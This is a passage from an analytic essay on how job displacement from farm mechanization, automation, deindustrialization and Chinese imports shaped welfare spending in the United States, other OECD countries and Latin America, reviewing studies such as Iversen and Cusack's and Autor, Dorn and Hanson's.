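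Alston and Ferrie's evidence from before mechanization is about programmes that threatened the supply of dependent labour. The Farm Security Administration lent money to poor tenants and sought better contracts for them, until southern members of Congress helped cut its budget in 1943. The bracero programme, which brought in Mexican farm workers from 1942 to 1964, had more support from southern members than from those of any other region, although only Arkansas and Texas in the South received many of these workers. Alston and Ferrie infer that planters wanted western growers to hire Mexicans rather than draw workers away from the South.

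The historian J. Morgan Kousser, reviewing the pair's 1999 book for the Independent Institute, points out that the wish for low wages alone would explain the same votes. Nobody knows how many planters provided old-age help or medical care, or how generous they were. Californian growers hired migrants without such paternalism and fought federal interference just as hard.

Kousser also notes that Congress brought farm workers into Social Security through laws passed in 1950, 1954 and 1956, before the cotton picker was in wide use. A defender of the theory could use DeWitt's point that a distant pension never threatened the planters' hold on their workers. But if so, planters also had little reason to oppose pensions for farm workers in 1935, and the theory loses one of its main examples.

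Civil rights may also explain the change in southern votes. Nearly 40% of Black adults in the South were registered to vote even before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and cities and suburbs were growing, so members of Congress depended less on planters. Some southern politicians began to court Black voters. Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican, won an estimated 15 to 20% of them in 1966 and later supported more generous food stamps. *Moderate Southern Senators, Hunger, and Welfare in the Long 1960s* (Ballantyne, 2023) describes other white politicians who accepted federal welfare programmes concentrated in northern cities because they hoped that Black residents would move there. In many places, local officials denied Black labourers jobs and food to encourage them to leave. Planters no longer needed these labourers, who in some counties might soon have enough votes to win office.

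Northern politics had also changed. Northern Democrats supported the anti-poverty bill almost unanimously, and the 1964 election gave their party such large majorities that the laws of 1965, including public health insurance for the elderly, depended less on southern consent. Meanwhile, Black migrants to northern cities had become voters whom those Democrats needed. Machines helped push people north, so migration is partly a rival explanation and partly a way mechanization affected politics. But the mechanical cotton picker probably accounts for no more than a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s. Falling cotton prices and government limits on cotton acreage also reduced the demand for hand-pickers.

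Mechanization thus helps explain why southern committee chairs let some bills through, but explains much less about why other politicians wanted them. Even the narrower claim lacks direct proof. Kousser asks for letters or statements in which members of Congress give the planters' new situation as a reason for their votes. In a more favourable review, *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, Collins concedes that strong statistical evidence is hard to produce because paternalism is hard to measure.

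### The automation scare

American unemployment was about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953. It rose in each later recession and did not fall all the way back in the recoveries. Computers and self-regulating machines were spreading in the same years, and many people linked them to the rise in unemployment. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation replaced workers. That year Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid for courses and living allowances for unemployed workers. Congress also created Trade Adjustment Assistance that year for workers displaced by imports.

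A group of writers, academics and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, thought training was hopelessly inadequate. In March 1964, as the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), they sent Johnson a memorandum on "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. They argued that people depend on jobs for the income to buy goods. If machines produced more with fewer workers, displaced workers could not buy the goods, firms would cut production, and others would lose their jobs too. They therefore asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income "as a matter of right".

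The memorandum's figures were less convincing than its logic. The official unemployment rate had stayed at or above 5.5% in the 1960s. Counting people who had stopped looking, the committee estimated that 8 million people wanted work, twice the official number. It also calculated that private industry had created only 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts. Hidden unemployment was a fair concern, but neither estimate showed that machines were causing the shortage of jobs. Robert Theobald, an economist who signed the memorandum, made a more testable prediction in an essay that The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History* revisits. He wrote that unemployment would rise and that "no conceivable rate of economic growth" would prevent it.

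The White House thanked the group and pointed to the War on Poverty and a planned commission on technology. Congress created that commission in August 1964, when the economy was already booming, according to The New York Review of Books. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and, later, the head of IBM. They reported in February 1966. By then, tax cuts and spending policies had helped reduce unemployment from 5.4% to about 4%.

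The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress explained the earlier rise in unemployment with simple arithmetic. Higher productivity means firms need fewer hours of work for the same output, while population growth brings more people looking for jobs. Unemployment therefore falls only if output grows faster than the combined growth of productivity and the labour force, minus any decline in hours per worker. Output grew by 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, when the labour force was growing faster. An extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented unemployment from rising. After 1960 output growth recovered to more than 4.5% a year and unemployment fell, contrary to Theobald's prediction.

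The commission found that technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, while total demand determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. Farm machines had driven many Black workers into cities just as semi-skilled factory jobs were disappearing. The commission wanted the government to spend about $2 billion on 500,000 public jobs for people employers passed over. It also wanted to raise unemployment benefits, which replaced about 35% of previous earnings on average, compared with more than 50% in most of the European countries it examined. The training programme still ran on an experimental scale, and some states would not let people draw unemployment benefits while they trained.

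The commission also asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the government pays families whose income falls below a set level and reduces the payment by only part of each extra dollar they earn. Existing assistance fell by a full dollar for every dollar earned, so many recipients gained nothing from working. The commission justified an income floor as a way for a rich country to relieve poverty, and expressly not as protection against automation. More than 1,000 economists endorsed a guaranteed income in May 1968, according to Remapping Debate's *The rise and fall of guaranteed income*. Unemployment was then below 4%, and the idea's original justification, mass technological unemployment, had by then lost credibility.

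### The defeat of the Family Assistance Plan

In 1969 President Richard Nixon, a Republican, proposed something close to a negative income tax for families with children. His Family Assistance Plan would initially have paid a family of four with no other income $1,600 a year, which was below the poverty line but well above what southern states paid. The plan would also have covered many working families. The House passed it in 1970, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected it 10 to 6. Liberals thought the payment was too low, conservatives thought the work requirements were too weak, and Nixon's own support had faded.

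In October 1972 the Senate voted 52 to 34 to set aside a more generous version. Ballantyne reports that 19 of the 22 senators from the former Confederate states voted for the motion and the other three did not vote. Those 19 votes were decisive, since the motion would have failed 33 to 34 without them, but it also needed the votes of 33 senators from other states.

The southerners' reasons are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Alston and Ferrie's theory. By 1972 machines had taken over the cotton harvest, yet southern politicians still defended cheap labour. Lester Maddox, the governor of Georgia, had warned that nobody would be willing to work as a maid or janitor. Senator Russell Long of Louisiana feared for shipyards, shoe factories and hosiery mills. The mechanical cotton picker had ended the planters' need for field hands, but many other southern employers still relied on low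 wages.

Training raised no such objection. Employer-centred theories of the welfare state would predict this, since employers could hire workers whom the government had paid to teach, while a guaranteed income would have let people turn down bad jobs. Training also fitted officials' belief that growth could supply enough jobs and that the remaining problem was to prepare people for them. Public jobs, which would have helped people whom no employer wanted even after training, had less support. In 1967 the Senate voted 40 to 31 against creating federal jobs for welfare recipients who could not find work.

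Most voters in the 1960s had work and little reason to expect that they would need an income floor. They were also hostile to paying people who could work but did not. When Senator William Spong of Virginia polled his newsletter's readers in 1971, 94% of the first 10,000 respondents said that able-bodied welfare recipients should have to take available work. They were not a representative sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide margin.

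The 1930s give only limited support for the idea that higher unemployment might have made a guaranteed income more popular. About a fifth of the labour force was out of work when Congress chose contributory insurance and means-tested assistance over Townsend's pension, and even that pension would have gone only to older people.

Congress was more willing to help poor people in ways that kept them working or limited what they could buy. In 1972 the Senate voted 49 to 5 for Long's proposal to give a tax credit only to low-paid workers with children. In 1969 it had voted 54 to 40 for a more generous food stamp bill, which would have failed without the votes of eight senators from the South, counting Kentucky. Families still had to pay part of the value of their stamps, which kept out many who had little or no cash. Congress abolished that payment in 1977, and food stamps became an income supplement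 that people could spend only on food.

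## Deindustrialization and the growth of social spending

Social spending in rich countries grew faster between 1960 and 1995 than in any earlier period. Iversen reports in *The Dynamics of Welfare State Expansion* that cash transfers rose from an average of 8.5% of GDP to over 20%, and spending on civilian public services from about 9% to over 16%. Over the same years, the share of workers in farming and industry fell from about 60% to about 30%. The growth in spending while the number of industrial workers was falling is a problem for the theory that their strength produced the welfare state.

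Iversen and Cusack (2000), in *The Causes of Welfare State Expansion*, argue that job losses in industry and farming caused much of the growth in social spending. They call the combined decline "deindustrialization" because rising productivity and saturated markets reduced employment in both sectors. Theirs is the most fully developed case that displacement enlarges welfare states. It is an alternative to the economist Dani Rodrik's view that governments spend more to protect people from unstable world markets.

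### Skills and benefits that do not transfer

A metalworker laid off by one car company can use most of the same skills at another. Fewer of those skills are useful in a chemical plant, and hardly any in a hotel or a bank. Even unskilled factory workers struggle to move into unskilled service jobs, which require what are loosely called social skills. A worker who has to leave manufacturing therefore faces longer unemployment and a larger pay cut than one who only changes employer.

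Workers who move from manufacturing to services often lose their health insurance and company pension. Employers offer these benefits partly to keep people whose skills fit one firm, so they have little reason to let workers keep them when they leave. Where a whole industry uses the same skills, its employers may run a joint scheme, but it doesn't cover workers who leave the industry. Only the state can offer protection that covers both manufacturing and services. Public pensions and health insurance reduce what workers lose by moving into services, early retirement and disability benefits spare older workers the move, and government jobs offer secure work to some of the others.

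Iversen and Cusack also expect employers who need specialized skills to support social spending, but Korpi's evidence on early social insurance counts against this. Their theory can stand without employer support, since pressure from frightened voters might be enough to raise spending.

The theory implies that demand for protection depends on how many people may have to change sector and how much they would lose by it. Germany, where vocational training teaches specific skills, should therefore react more strongly to the same loss of jobs than the United States, where schools teach general ones. Testing this directly would require data on how well skills transfer between every pair of occupations and how likely each worker is to have to switch. Iversen concedes that such data are far out of reach, so he uses deindustrialization as a proxy, because the gap between factory and service work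 is unusually wide and so many factory jobs disappeared.

### When higher risk reduces demand for protection

Iversen imagines ranking a country's people from most to least likely to lose their livelihood and plotting their risk as a curve. A change that makes everyone less secure raises the whole curve, which gives the pivotal voter, whose support a majority needs, more reason to pay for insurance. Other changes only tilt the curve, making some people less secure and others more secure. New technology may do this by raising demand for highly skilled workers and lowering it for everyone else.

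The pivotal voter probably has a more secure job than the median worker, partly because people in insecure jobs vote less often. If job risk shifts from that voter to workers at the bottom, support for redistribution falls among the people who decide elections, even though the workers at the bottom need it more.

Iversen treats deindustrialization as raising the whole curve. This is plausible for the early 1960s, when more than half of workers had jobs on farms or in industry and most voters could imagine losing one, but less so for the 1990s, when about 30% of workers had such jobs.

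There is little evidence that a rise in risk mainly for the least secure reduces social spending. Iversen treats high unemployment as a sign of such a rise. After setting aside the automatic cost of extra claimants, he finds that higher unemployment went with lower spending on public services. But high unemployment also reduces tax revenue, which could force the same cuts whatever voters wanted. The theory should also apply to transfers, but the estimate for them is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

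### The model, term by term

Iversen and Cusack follow 15 OECD countries from 1961 to 1993, which gives 495 observations, one for each country in each year. They analyse transfers and civilian public services separately, each as a percentage of GDP. The second category is broader than social spending, because it includes schools and ordinary administration. They use an error correction model, which explains how much spending changes from one year to the next:

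change in spending = c + b₁ × last year's spending + b₂ × last year's deindustrialization + b₃ × this year's change in deindustrialization + other factors + error

The constant c differs for each country and absorbs lasting national differences, such as a constitution that makes laws hard to pass.

The coefficient b₁ should lie between −1 and 0, so that spending returns towards a level that fits the country's circumstances. If b₁ were −0.1, a country spending 10 points of GDP above that level would cut 1 point the next year, 0.9 the year after, and so on.

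The coefficient b₂ measures the lasting effect of deindustrialization, and b₃ measures an immediate effect that fades. If b₃ alone differed from zero, spending would rise while factories were closing and then fall back.

Deindustrialization is defined as 100 minus the percentage of working-age people who have jobs in manufacturing or farming, so a country where 40% work in those sectors scores 60. If the percentage were of employed people instead, a government that hired more nurses would make its country look less industrial.

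The other factors include openness to trade and capital, the parties in government, voter turnout and the strength of unions. Two more account for spending growth that happens without any new policy decision. For transfers, Iversen and Cusack multiply last year's average benefit by the rise in the share of people who are unemployed or over 65. This removes much of the increase that comes from having more claimants, but not the part due to younger people on early retirement or disability benefits. For public services, they adjust for the rising relative cost of services such as schooling, where pay tends to keep up with other wages but output per teacher hardly grows.

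### How large the effect is

In the long run, spending and deindustrialization both stop changing. Setting the two changes to zero and solving for spending shows that one extra point of deindustrialization eventually raises spending by b₂ ÷ (−b₁).

The article's table of results gives 0.66 for transfers (0.044 ÷ 0.067) and 0.61 for public services (0.031 ÷ 0.051). So when another 1% of working-age people no longer have farm or factory jobs, transfers eventually rise by about two-thirds of a percentage point of GDP and public services by slightly less. All four deindustrialization estimates, lasting and immediate, are statistically significant at the 1% level.

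The article's text puts the long-run effect on transfers at about 0.4, but the figure from its table is 0.66. For services, the text's figure of 0.6 agrees with the table. Iversen's chapter, which groups the same years into three-year periods, gives 0.14 ÷ 0.33 for transfers, or 0.42, so the lower figure may have come from an earlier version of the analysis. The text also has spending rising by a full point at once, whereas the table implies 0.14 points for transfers and 0.09 for services.

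Both estimates imply that transfers rise, but the choice between them matters for a country like Sweden, where employment in farming and manufacturing fell by 17.7 percentage points between 1962 and 1993. That fall would eventually raise transfers by 11.7 points of GDP at the higher estimate and 7.1 at the lower. In the United States, the fall was 5.3 points, which would raise transfers by 3.5 or 2.1 points of GDP.

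Transfers adjust slowly. With b₁ at −0.067, they close about 7% of the remaining gap each year, and a permanent one-point loss of employment would take some thirty years to raise them by 0.6 points. Spending could thus keep rising long after the factories had closed. Iversen and Cusack, following Pierson, attribute this persistence to recipients who defend their benefits.

They also claim that deindustrialization explains about half the variance in spending, because a change of one standard deviation in deindustrialization is associated with a change of about half a standard deviation in spending. This overstates the share. In the simplest case, with a single explanatory factor, a relationship of that strength explains about a quarter of the variance.

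Iversen uses the estimates for a thought experiment. Between 1960 and 1995, employment in farming and industry fell by 22 percentage points in Sweden and by 6 in the United States. If the American decline had been as steep as Sweden's, the United States would have lost more than 20 million additional jobs, and the model predicts that public spending would have settled at 40% of GDP instead of 25%. If this is right, southern committee chairs and hostility to idle workers explain little of why American spending was lower. But the calculation assumes that the United States would have reacted like the average of the fifteen countries, even though its private service firms were unusually good at taking in workers.

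### Three national paths

The table shows where the jobs went between 1962 and 1993 in six of the countries. All figures are percentage points of the working-age population. The last column also accounts for small changes in the armed forces, and a negative number means a country gained more jobs than it lost.

| Country | Lost in farming and manufacturing | Gained in private services | Gained in civilian government | Not absorbed |
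|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.3 | 13.3 | 3.5 | −10.0 |
| Canada | 8.1 | 11.4 | 6.2 | −8.8 |
| Sweden | 17.7 | 2.9 | 14.4 | 0.8 |
| Denmark | 21.0 | 5.2 | 14.9 | 1.6 |
| Germany | 15.4 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| France | 20.9 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 8.0 |

Iversen and Cusack trace these differences first to how countries set wages. Productivity grows slowly in most services. By Iversen's figures, it rose by 0.4% a year in private services between 1970 and 1994, compared with 2.1% in manufacturing. If unions and employers bargain centrally and keep wages close together, a waiter's pay has to keep up with a car worker's, so restaurant meals keep getting more expensive and restaurants hire fewer people. Where bargaining is decentralized, low-wage service jobs multiply. For each point of employment lost in the old sectors, private services failed to absorb about 0.3 points in countries with decentralized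 bargaining and about four times as much in those with centralized bargaining.

American and Canadian governments therefore had fewer people without work to support. The transition instead widened wage gaps among their workers, and somewhat more generous transfers only partly made up for this.

In Scandinavia, left governments hired people into schools, hospitals and care services. This protected both employment and equality, and gave everyone access to services at little or no charge. A typical left government eventually spent about 2 percentage points of GDP more on public services than a typical right one. The governing party had no detectable effect on total spending on transfers, although it may well have affected who received them.

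Christian democratic and other right-wing governments in countries with centralized bargaining were more reluctant to hire public employees. Germany and France instead moved people out of the labour market, mostly through early retirement. Elsewhere in this group, families did much of the work that public employees did in Scandinavia. Only about 60% of women in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany were in the labour force, compared with 71 to 75% in Scandinavia and the United States.

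The early-exit path is expensive. As more people came to depend on transfers, total spending rose, even though the amount per person was lower than it would otherwise have been, presumably because governments were trying to limit the bill.

Some other countries fit the scheme less well than the six in the table. Finland lost 27.6 points of employment from farms and factories, and private services and the state had still not made up for 14.9 of them by 1993, though Finland was in a deep recession that year. Left governments and centralized bargaining also tended to occur in the same countries, with a correlation of 0.8, so fifteen countries are too few to show much about which mattered more.

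### What caused the job losses

Iversen and Cusack also analyzed what determined employment in farming and manufacturing in 14 countries from 1964 to 1990, to test whether trade or taxes had caused deindustrialization. If cheap imports had closed the factories, trade would be the underlying cause of the growth in social spending. If high taxes had closed them, welfare states would have caused deindustrialization rather than the reverse.

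Domestic factors added 35 percentage points to the share of variation the model explained, while trade balances and openness to capital added 5. Employment fell faster where productivity grew faster. As countries became richer, people at first bought more manufactured goods and food and then turned to services. Government spending had no detectable effect on industrial employment. Trade deficits with poorer countries were associated with slightly more employment in farming and manufacturing, the opposite of what the import explanation predicts. Other economists disagreed at the time. One estimate attributed half of the fall in manufacturing between 1970 and 1990 to trade with poorer countries, while others attributed at most a sixth.

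Countries that had industrialized late had more jobs to lose in the old sectors. Industrial employment peaked at 31% of adults in Sweden and 22% in the United States. Across the fifteen countries, the size of the old sectors in 1962 had a correlation of about 0.85 with their later decline, while openness to trade had a correlation of about 0.17 with that decline.

The "domestic" label, however, covers both labour-saving machines and consumers spending their money on holidays instead of refrigerators. Some of the productivity growth may also have been a response to imports. The analysis therefore supports a claim about the loss of industrial work in general, but it can't isolate the share due to machines.

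### Weaknesses of the evidence

The most serious statistical worry is that social spending and the share of people outside farms and factories both rose in nearly every rich country after 1960, and two unrelated trends can look closely connected in a regression. Kittel and Winner (2005), in *How reliable is pooled analysis in political economy*, examine this and other pitfalls of combining countries and years in one data set, using a different study of globalization and spending as their example. Iversen and Cusack's listed controls for the spending results include a constant for each country but none for each year, so anything that raised spending everywhere at the same time could inflate the estimated effect of deindustrialization.

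Comparing countries instead of years avoids part of this problem but provides weaker support. Countries that lost old-sector jobs faster did increase spending faster, but Iversen describes this association as about as strong as the one between trade openness and spending. He and Cusack dismiss the trade association as spurious because it disappears once they add better controls. The deindustrialization result, however, held when they left out one country at a time, dropped the political factors or grouped the years differently.

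A second weakness is that the measure counts jobs, not lay-offs. Industry can shrink without anyone being dismissed if older workers retire and young people go straight into office work. Iversen replies that fewer openings make the remaining workers less secure even if no one is dismissed. When the pair separated the two sectors, the loss of manufacturing jobs had a somewhat larger effect than the loss of farm jobs (0.045 against 0.035 for transfers). This supports the theory, since farming shrinks largely because farmers' children choose other work, so fewer people have to abandon a trade in mid-career. But the difference is small, and the study contains no evidence of what voters wanted.

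The figures also measure spending more directly than legal rights to benefits. Iversen and Cusack report that deindustrialization made transfers more "generous", which they define as transfers relative to GDP, divided by the share of the population without work. That ratio rises when a larger fraction of those people claim benefits, even if no benefit goes up. Iversen's chapter comes closer to measuring entitlements by analysing unemployment replacement rates after the 1973 oil shock. Each point of deindustrialization was associated with a lasting rise of roughly 1 to 2 percentage points in the replacement rate. This is better evidence that laws became more generous, but it rests on only 90 observations and one programme.

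Iversen and Cusack's data end in 1993, before the surge in Chinese imports. Busemeyer (2009), in *From myth to reality*, points out that nearly all studies of globalization and spending stopped in the mid-1990s and assumed that the relationship had been the same since the 1960s. He extends the period into the 2000s, looks at changes in trade rather than its level, and finds that growing openness was associated with lower public spending. This undermines the claim that trade hardly matters, at least for later decades, but leaves open whether deindustrialization had the effect Iversen and Cusack report in the earlier ones.

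Iversen expected the effect to run out. Once most people worked in services, he argued, support for expanding the welfare state further would weaken, and people in secure jobs would have less reason to share the risks of people in insecure ones. He named Austria, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, which still had large industrial workforces, as the most likely places for more growth. His general forecast looks too pessimistic about spending. Kerstenetzky (2021), in *Great Recession, Great Regression*, finds that welfare states across the OECD kept growing in the twenty-first century while governments repeatedly passed cutbacks, and suggests calling this "expansionary retrenchment". As people live longer and jobs and families become less dependable, the need for support can raise spending faster than reforms reduce it.

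### Latin America

Factory workers in Latin America who lost their jobs often had no secure service job to move to, and many became self-employed or took precarious work. Trade also played a larger part in their displacement than it seems to have in the fifteen rich countries. *Trade Liberalization, Deindustrialization, and Inequality*, a study of middle-income countries in the region, finds that opening to foreign competition sped up the decline of industry and destroyed formal jobs, meaning those with a registered employer.

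Social insurance in the region had mainly covered people in formal jobs. A street vendor has no employer to pay half the contributions and rarely contributes for long enough to draw a pension, so better contributory benefits would help little. Carnes and Mares (2014), in *Coalitional realignment and the adoption of non-contributory social insurance programmes*, argue that growing insecurity led such workers to favour benefits financed from general taxes, and that politicians were keen to provide them.

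The evidence supports a narrow version of this argument. *The causes of welfare state expansion in democratic middle-income countries* (Dorlach, 2020), a review of the research, reports that countries with more insecure labour markets were more likely to adopt non-contributory pensions. But adoption shows only that a law exists, so a pension that pays very little counts as much as one that people can live on.

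Dorlach considers it unclear whether deindustrialization enlarged Latin American welfare states overall. Holland and Schneider (2017), in *Easy and Hard Redistribution*, call the spread of non-contributory benefits in the 2000s an "easy" stage of redistribution. The older contributory schemes still absorbed most of the welfare budget and changed much less. Governments across the developing world were also cutting back farm subsidies, land reform and other support that had long substituted for formal benefits for the poor.

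A rival explanation for the timing is that high commodity prices and low interest rates gave South American governments more to spend in the 2000s. Chile, the world's largest copper exporter, passed its non-contributory pension reform in January 2008, just after a budget surplus of 8.8% of GDP. Argentina had raised central government revenue from 12% of GDP in 1990 to 23% in 2004 before it expanded its programmes. Revenue explains why governments could afford the new benefits when they did, though insecurity may explain why those benefits were non-contributory.

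The pandemic later put millions of people out of work at once, and emergency transfers reached many informal workers whom ordinary programmes had missed. Arnold reports for the OECD that governments gradually withdrew or reduced many of these payments after the health crisis, and coverage again extended to only part of the population.

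## Trade, offshoring and compensation for the losers

In 1978 the political scientist David Cameron showed that, among 18 OECD countries, those that traded the most also had the largest public sectors. *State Capacity and the Quality of Policies* sets out the usual explanation, the compensation hypothesis. A small country gains a lot from trade, but its workers depend on foreign customers and prices that their government can't control. Voters accept that risk if the state protects them when a foreign market collapses. On this view, large welfare states and open trade support each other, as they seem to in Scandinavia and the Netherlands.

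The efficiency hypothesis predicts the opposite. Owners of capital can move it to countries with lower taxes, and lenders penalize governments that run deficits, so governments have to cut taxes and then spending, even if voters want more social protection.

### Openness and risk

The best-known evidence for compensation comes from Dani Rodrik. In *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998), he compared over 100 countries and found that the more open ones had larger governments, among rich and poor countries alike. If governments grow in order to insure people, the link should be strongest where trade is riskiest. Rodrik measured that risk by how much a country's export prices fluctuated relative to its import prices, and by how few products it exported. In simplified form, he estimated:

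government size = a + b₁ × openness + b₂ × (openness × external risk) + other factors

Here b₁ is the effect of openness in a country with no external risk, and b₂ is how much that effect grows as risk rises. In Rodrik's working paper, b₂ was statistically significant, while b₁ lost its significance or turned negative. By this estimate, openness enlarges government in a country that depends on selling copper, but not in one that sells many goods at stable prices.

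Much of Rodrik's evidence concerns government consumption, which is state spending on public services and the staff who provide them. He regards government as the "safe" sector, with jobs that don't depend on world markets. A country could therefore fit his theory by hiring more public employees, without giving anyone a legal right to unemployment benefit.

Alesina and Wacziarg (1998) offer a simpler explanation in *Openness, country size and government*. Small countries trade more, and they also spend a larger share of GDP on government consumption, perhaps because fewer taxpayers share the cost of a parliament and a tax office. This could produce Cameron's pattern without any demand for insurance. Country size less easily explains why the pattern is strongest where trade is riskiest, unless small countries also tend to have the riskiest exports.

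The political scientist Geoffrey Garrett, who made the compensation argument for rich countries, assumed that trade made jobs and incomes there less stable. Iversen tested this in 16 OECD countries. He measured how much the annual growth of manufacturing output, employment and real wages varied between 1970 and 1993, and compared this with the share of manufacturing output each country exported. Employment and wages were no more volatile in countries that exported a larger share, and output was, if anything, slightly steadier. Manufacturing was also no more volatile than personal and community services, which are hardly traded. Iversen suggests that exporters spread their risks by selling in several countries.

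His test does not detect steady decline. An industry that shrinks by 5% every year has no volatility by this measure, although thousands of its workers may lose their jobs for good.

Iversen's result contradicts Rodrik's less directly than it seems to, because Rodrik's sample included many poor countries that depended on a few commodities. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019) proposes that openness goes with bigger government only in democracies with volatile export prices. That fits both results, but the compensation hypothesis would then explain little about government size in rich countries with varied exports.

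### Spending as trade grew

Even among rich countries, the correlation between trade openness and public spending has disappeared. Busemeyer measures openness as the average of exports and imports as a percentage of GDP. In 1980, each extra point of openness was associated with total public spending about half a point of GDP higher, and social spending about a fifth of a point higher. By 2000, neither association was distinguishable from zero.

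His finding that growing openness was associated with lower spending comes from changes within 21 countries from 1980 to 2004. A 25-point rise in openness, roughly what Ireland experienced between 1987 and 2004, predicts a fall of 3.7 points of GDP in total public spending and 1.9 points in social spending. Rodrik had also found a negative relationship in OECD countries over time, though other scholars mostly cite him for the positive one.

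Busemeyer's results are weak evidence for the efficiency hypothesis, which holds that trade forces governments to cut social spending. They are better evidence against the compensation hypothesis, which holds that governments spend more to protect people who lose from trade. When an export boom raises GDP, social spending falls as a share of GDP even if no benefit changes, and his controls for income and unemployment may remove only part of that effect. In his error correction model, the lasting effect of openness on social spending was indistinguishable from zero. He doesn't claim to have confirmed the efficiency hypothesis, and suspects that trade gradually shifted power from labour to capital.

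Both hypotheses could be partly right if trade makes voters want more spending but limits what governments provide. Busemeyer and Garritzmann (2017), in *The effect of economic globalization on compensatory and social investment policies compared*, tested this with a 2006 survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries. Respondents said whether the government should spend more in various areas, after a warning that much more spending might require higher taxes. Their model predicts that 64% of people would want more education spending in a country as closed as Japan, compared with 86% in one as open as Ireland. Openness had no detectable effect on support for unemployment benefits. Whether a person's own job was easy to move abroad made no difference to their support for education spending.

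Busemeyer and Garritzmann conclude that people would rather avoid unemployment by improving their skills than receive compensation afterwards. The result is fragile because it appears only after they control for inequality and disappears if they use trade figures from 2005 instead of 2000. They take this disappearance as a sign that trade openness shapes opinion rather than the reverse. But openness usually changes slowly, so a solid relationship should survive a five-year shift in the data.

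Spending did not follow demand. In 21 countries between 1995 and 2008, openness had no consistent effect on education budgets. Spending on unemployment benefits fell as countries became more open, though the decline was statistically clear in only one of three versions of the analysis.

### Chinese imports and government transfers

Comparing regions of one country avoids many of these problems. Chinese goods rose from 0.6% of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007, and some regions faced far more competition from them than others. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure from the industries it already had:

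exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of national jobs in the industry × growth in US imports from China) ÷ workers in the zone

Suppose a zone has 10,000 workers and 2% of the country's furniture jobs, and Chinese furniture imports grow by $1 billion. The formula assigns $20 million of that growth to the zone, or $2,000 per worker.

American imports can rise because Americans want to buy more, which would help local firms too. Autor and colleagues therefore used the growth of Chinese imports in other rich countries as an instrument, to isolate the part of the increase that came from changes within China. This works less well if the same new machines were shrinking the same industries in all rich countries, because the estimated effect of Chinese imports could then include some of the machines' effect. But Chinese exports grew much faster than those of other poor and middle-income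 countries, which suggests the main causes were in China.

They estimate that Chinese competition caused a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. The table shows how much yearly government transfers rose over a decade for each additional $1,000 of imports per worker. Between 2000 and 2007, a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure faced roughly $1,000 more than one at the 25th.

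| Transfer | Rise per resident | Rise in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18.27 | 0.5 |
| Social Security retirement | $10.00 | 0.7 |
| Social Security disability | $8.40 | 2.0 |
| Federal means-tested income assistance | $7.20 | 3.1 |
| Education and training | $3.71 | 2.8 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 | 3.5 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 | 15.5 |
| All transfers, including others | $57.73 | 1.0 |

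Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme meant for these workers, grew fastest in percentage terms but provided only 0.4% of the extra money. Disability insurance provided more than thirty times as much. The dollar estimates for medical benefits, unemployment benefits and trade assistance are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the disability insurance estimate is much more precise. Trade assistance is temporary, while most people who go on disability insurance stay on it until they retire or die.

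Transfers replaced only a small part of the lost income. For each $1,000 of exposure, wages and salaries fell by $549 a year per working-age adult, while transfers rose by $58 per resident, or $113 per worker. The increase in transfers required no new legislation because more people claimed benefits under existing rules.

The losses also lasted. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues) followed individual workers from 1992 to 2007 and found that those who started in the exposed industries earned less in total and were more likely to receive disability benefits. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment and incomes in the exposed zones were still lower in 2019, nine years after the import surge levelled off.

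### Local budgets

While federal transfers rose in these places, local governments had less to spend. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, trace this shortfall to the housing market. American local governments raise about 60% of their revenue themselves, and most of their tax revenue comes from property. When a factory closes, people earn less, house prices fall, and so do tax receipts.

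Feler and Senses estimate that for each $1,000 of imports per worker, house values fell by 5.4% and the revenue that local governments raised themselves fell by 2.9%, relative to less exposed places. State and federal grants did not rise to replace the lost revenue. Local spending per head fell by 7.7% on public welfare, 6.8% on housing, 2.4% on public transport and 0.9% on education. Police and fire budgets held steady, but property crime rose by 3.5%. Poverty also rose, increasing the need for several of these services.

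These declines are relative. Local spending generally rose between 1990 and 2007, so spending in many exposed places probably grew more slowly rather than fell. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"*, confirmed the main results and found that much of the decline was in spending on fixed assets. Local governments also drew on their cash and investments. Some of the harm may therefore have fallen on future buildings and equipment more than on current services.

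The mechanism resembles the efficiency hypothesis, except that help shrinks because the tax base shrinks, without anyone having to threaten to move capital abroad. State governments could in principle help pay, but state grants fell when the rest of the state also faced heavy import competition, so states that depended on exposed industries had the least to give. Whether a programme grows or shrinks when jobs disappear therefore depends partly on which level of government pays for it.

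### How members of Congress voted

*How legislators respond to localized economic shocks* (Feigenbaum and Hall, 2015) examines votes in the House of Representatives from 1990 to 2010, using the same measure of Chinese competition. Members whose districts faced more competition cast more protectionist votes on trade bills, but did not change how they voted on anything else, including federal benefits.

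Import competition also had no effect on whether incumbents won re-election, faced a primary challenge or lost the seat to the other party. Feigenbaum and Hall infer that members protected themselves by taking the right position on trade. If so, they had little electoral reason to propose better benefits as well. House votes are an incomplete measure, because party leaders decide which bills reach the floor and members can seek money for their districts in other ways. Still, the members under most pressure tried to limit imports and showed no more interest in compensation generally than other members did.

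### Trade Adjustment Assistance

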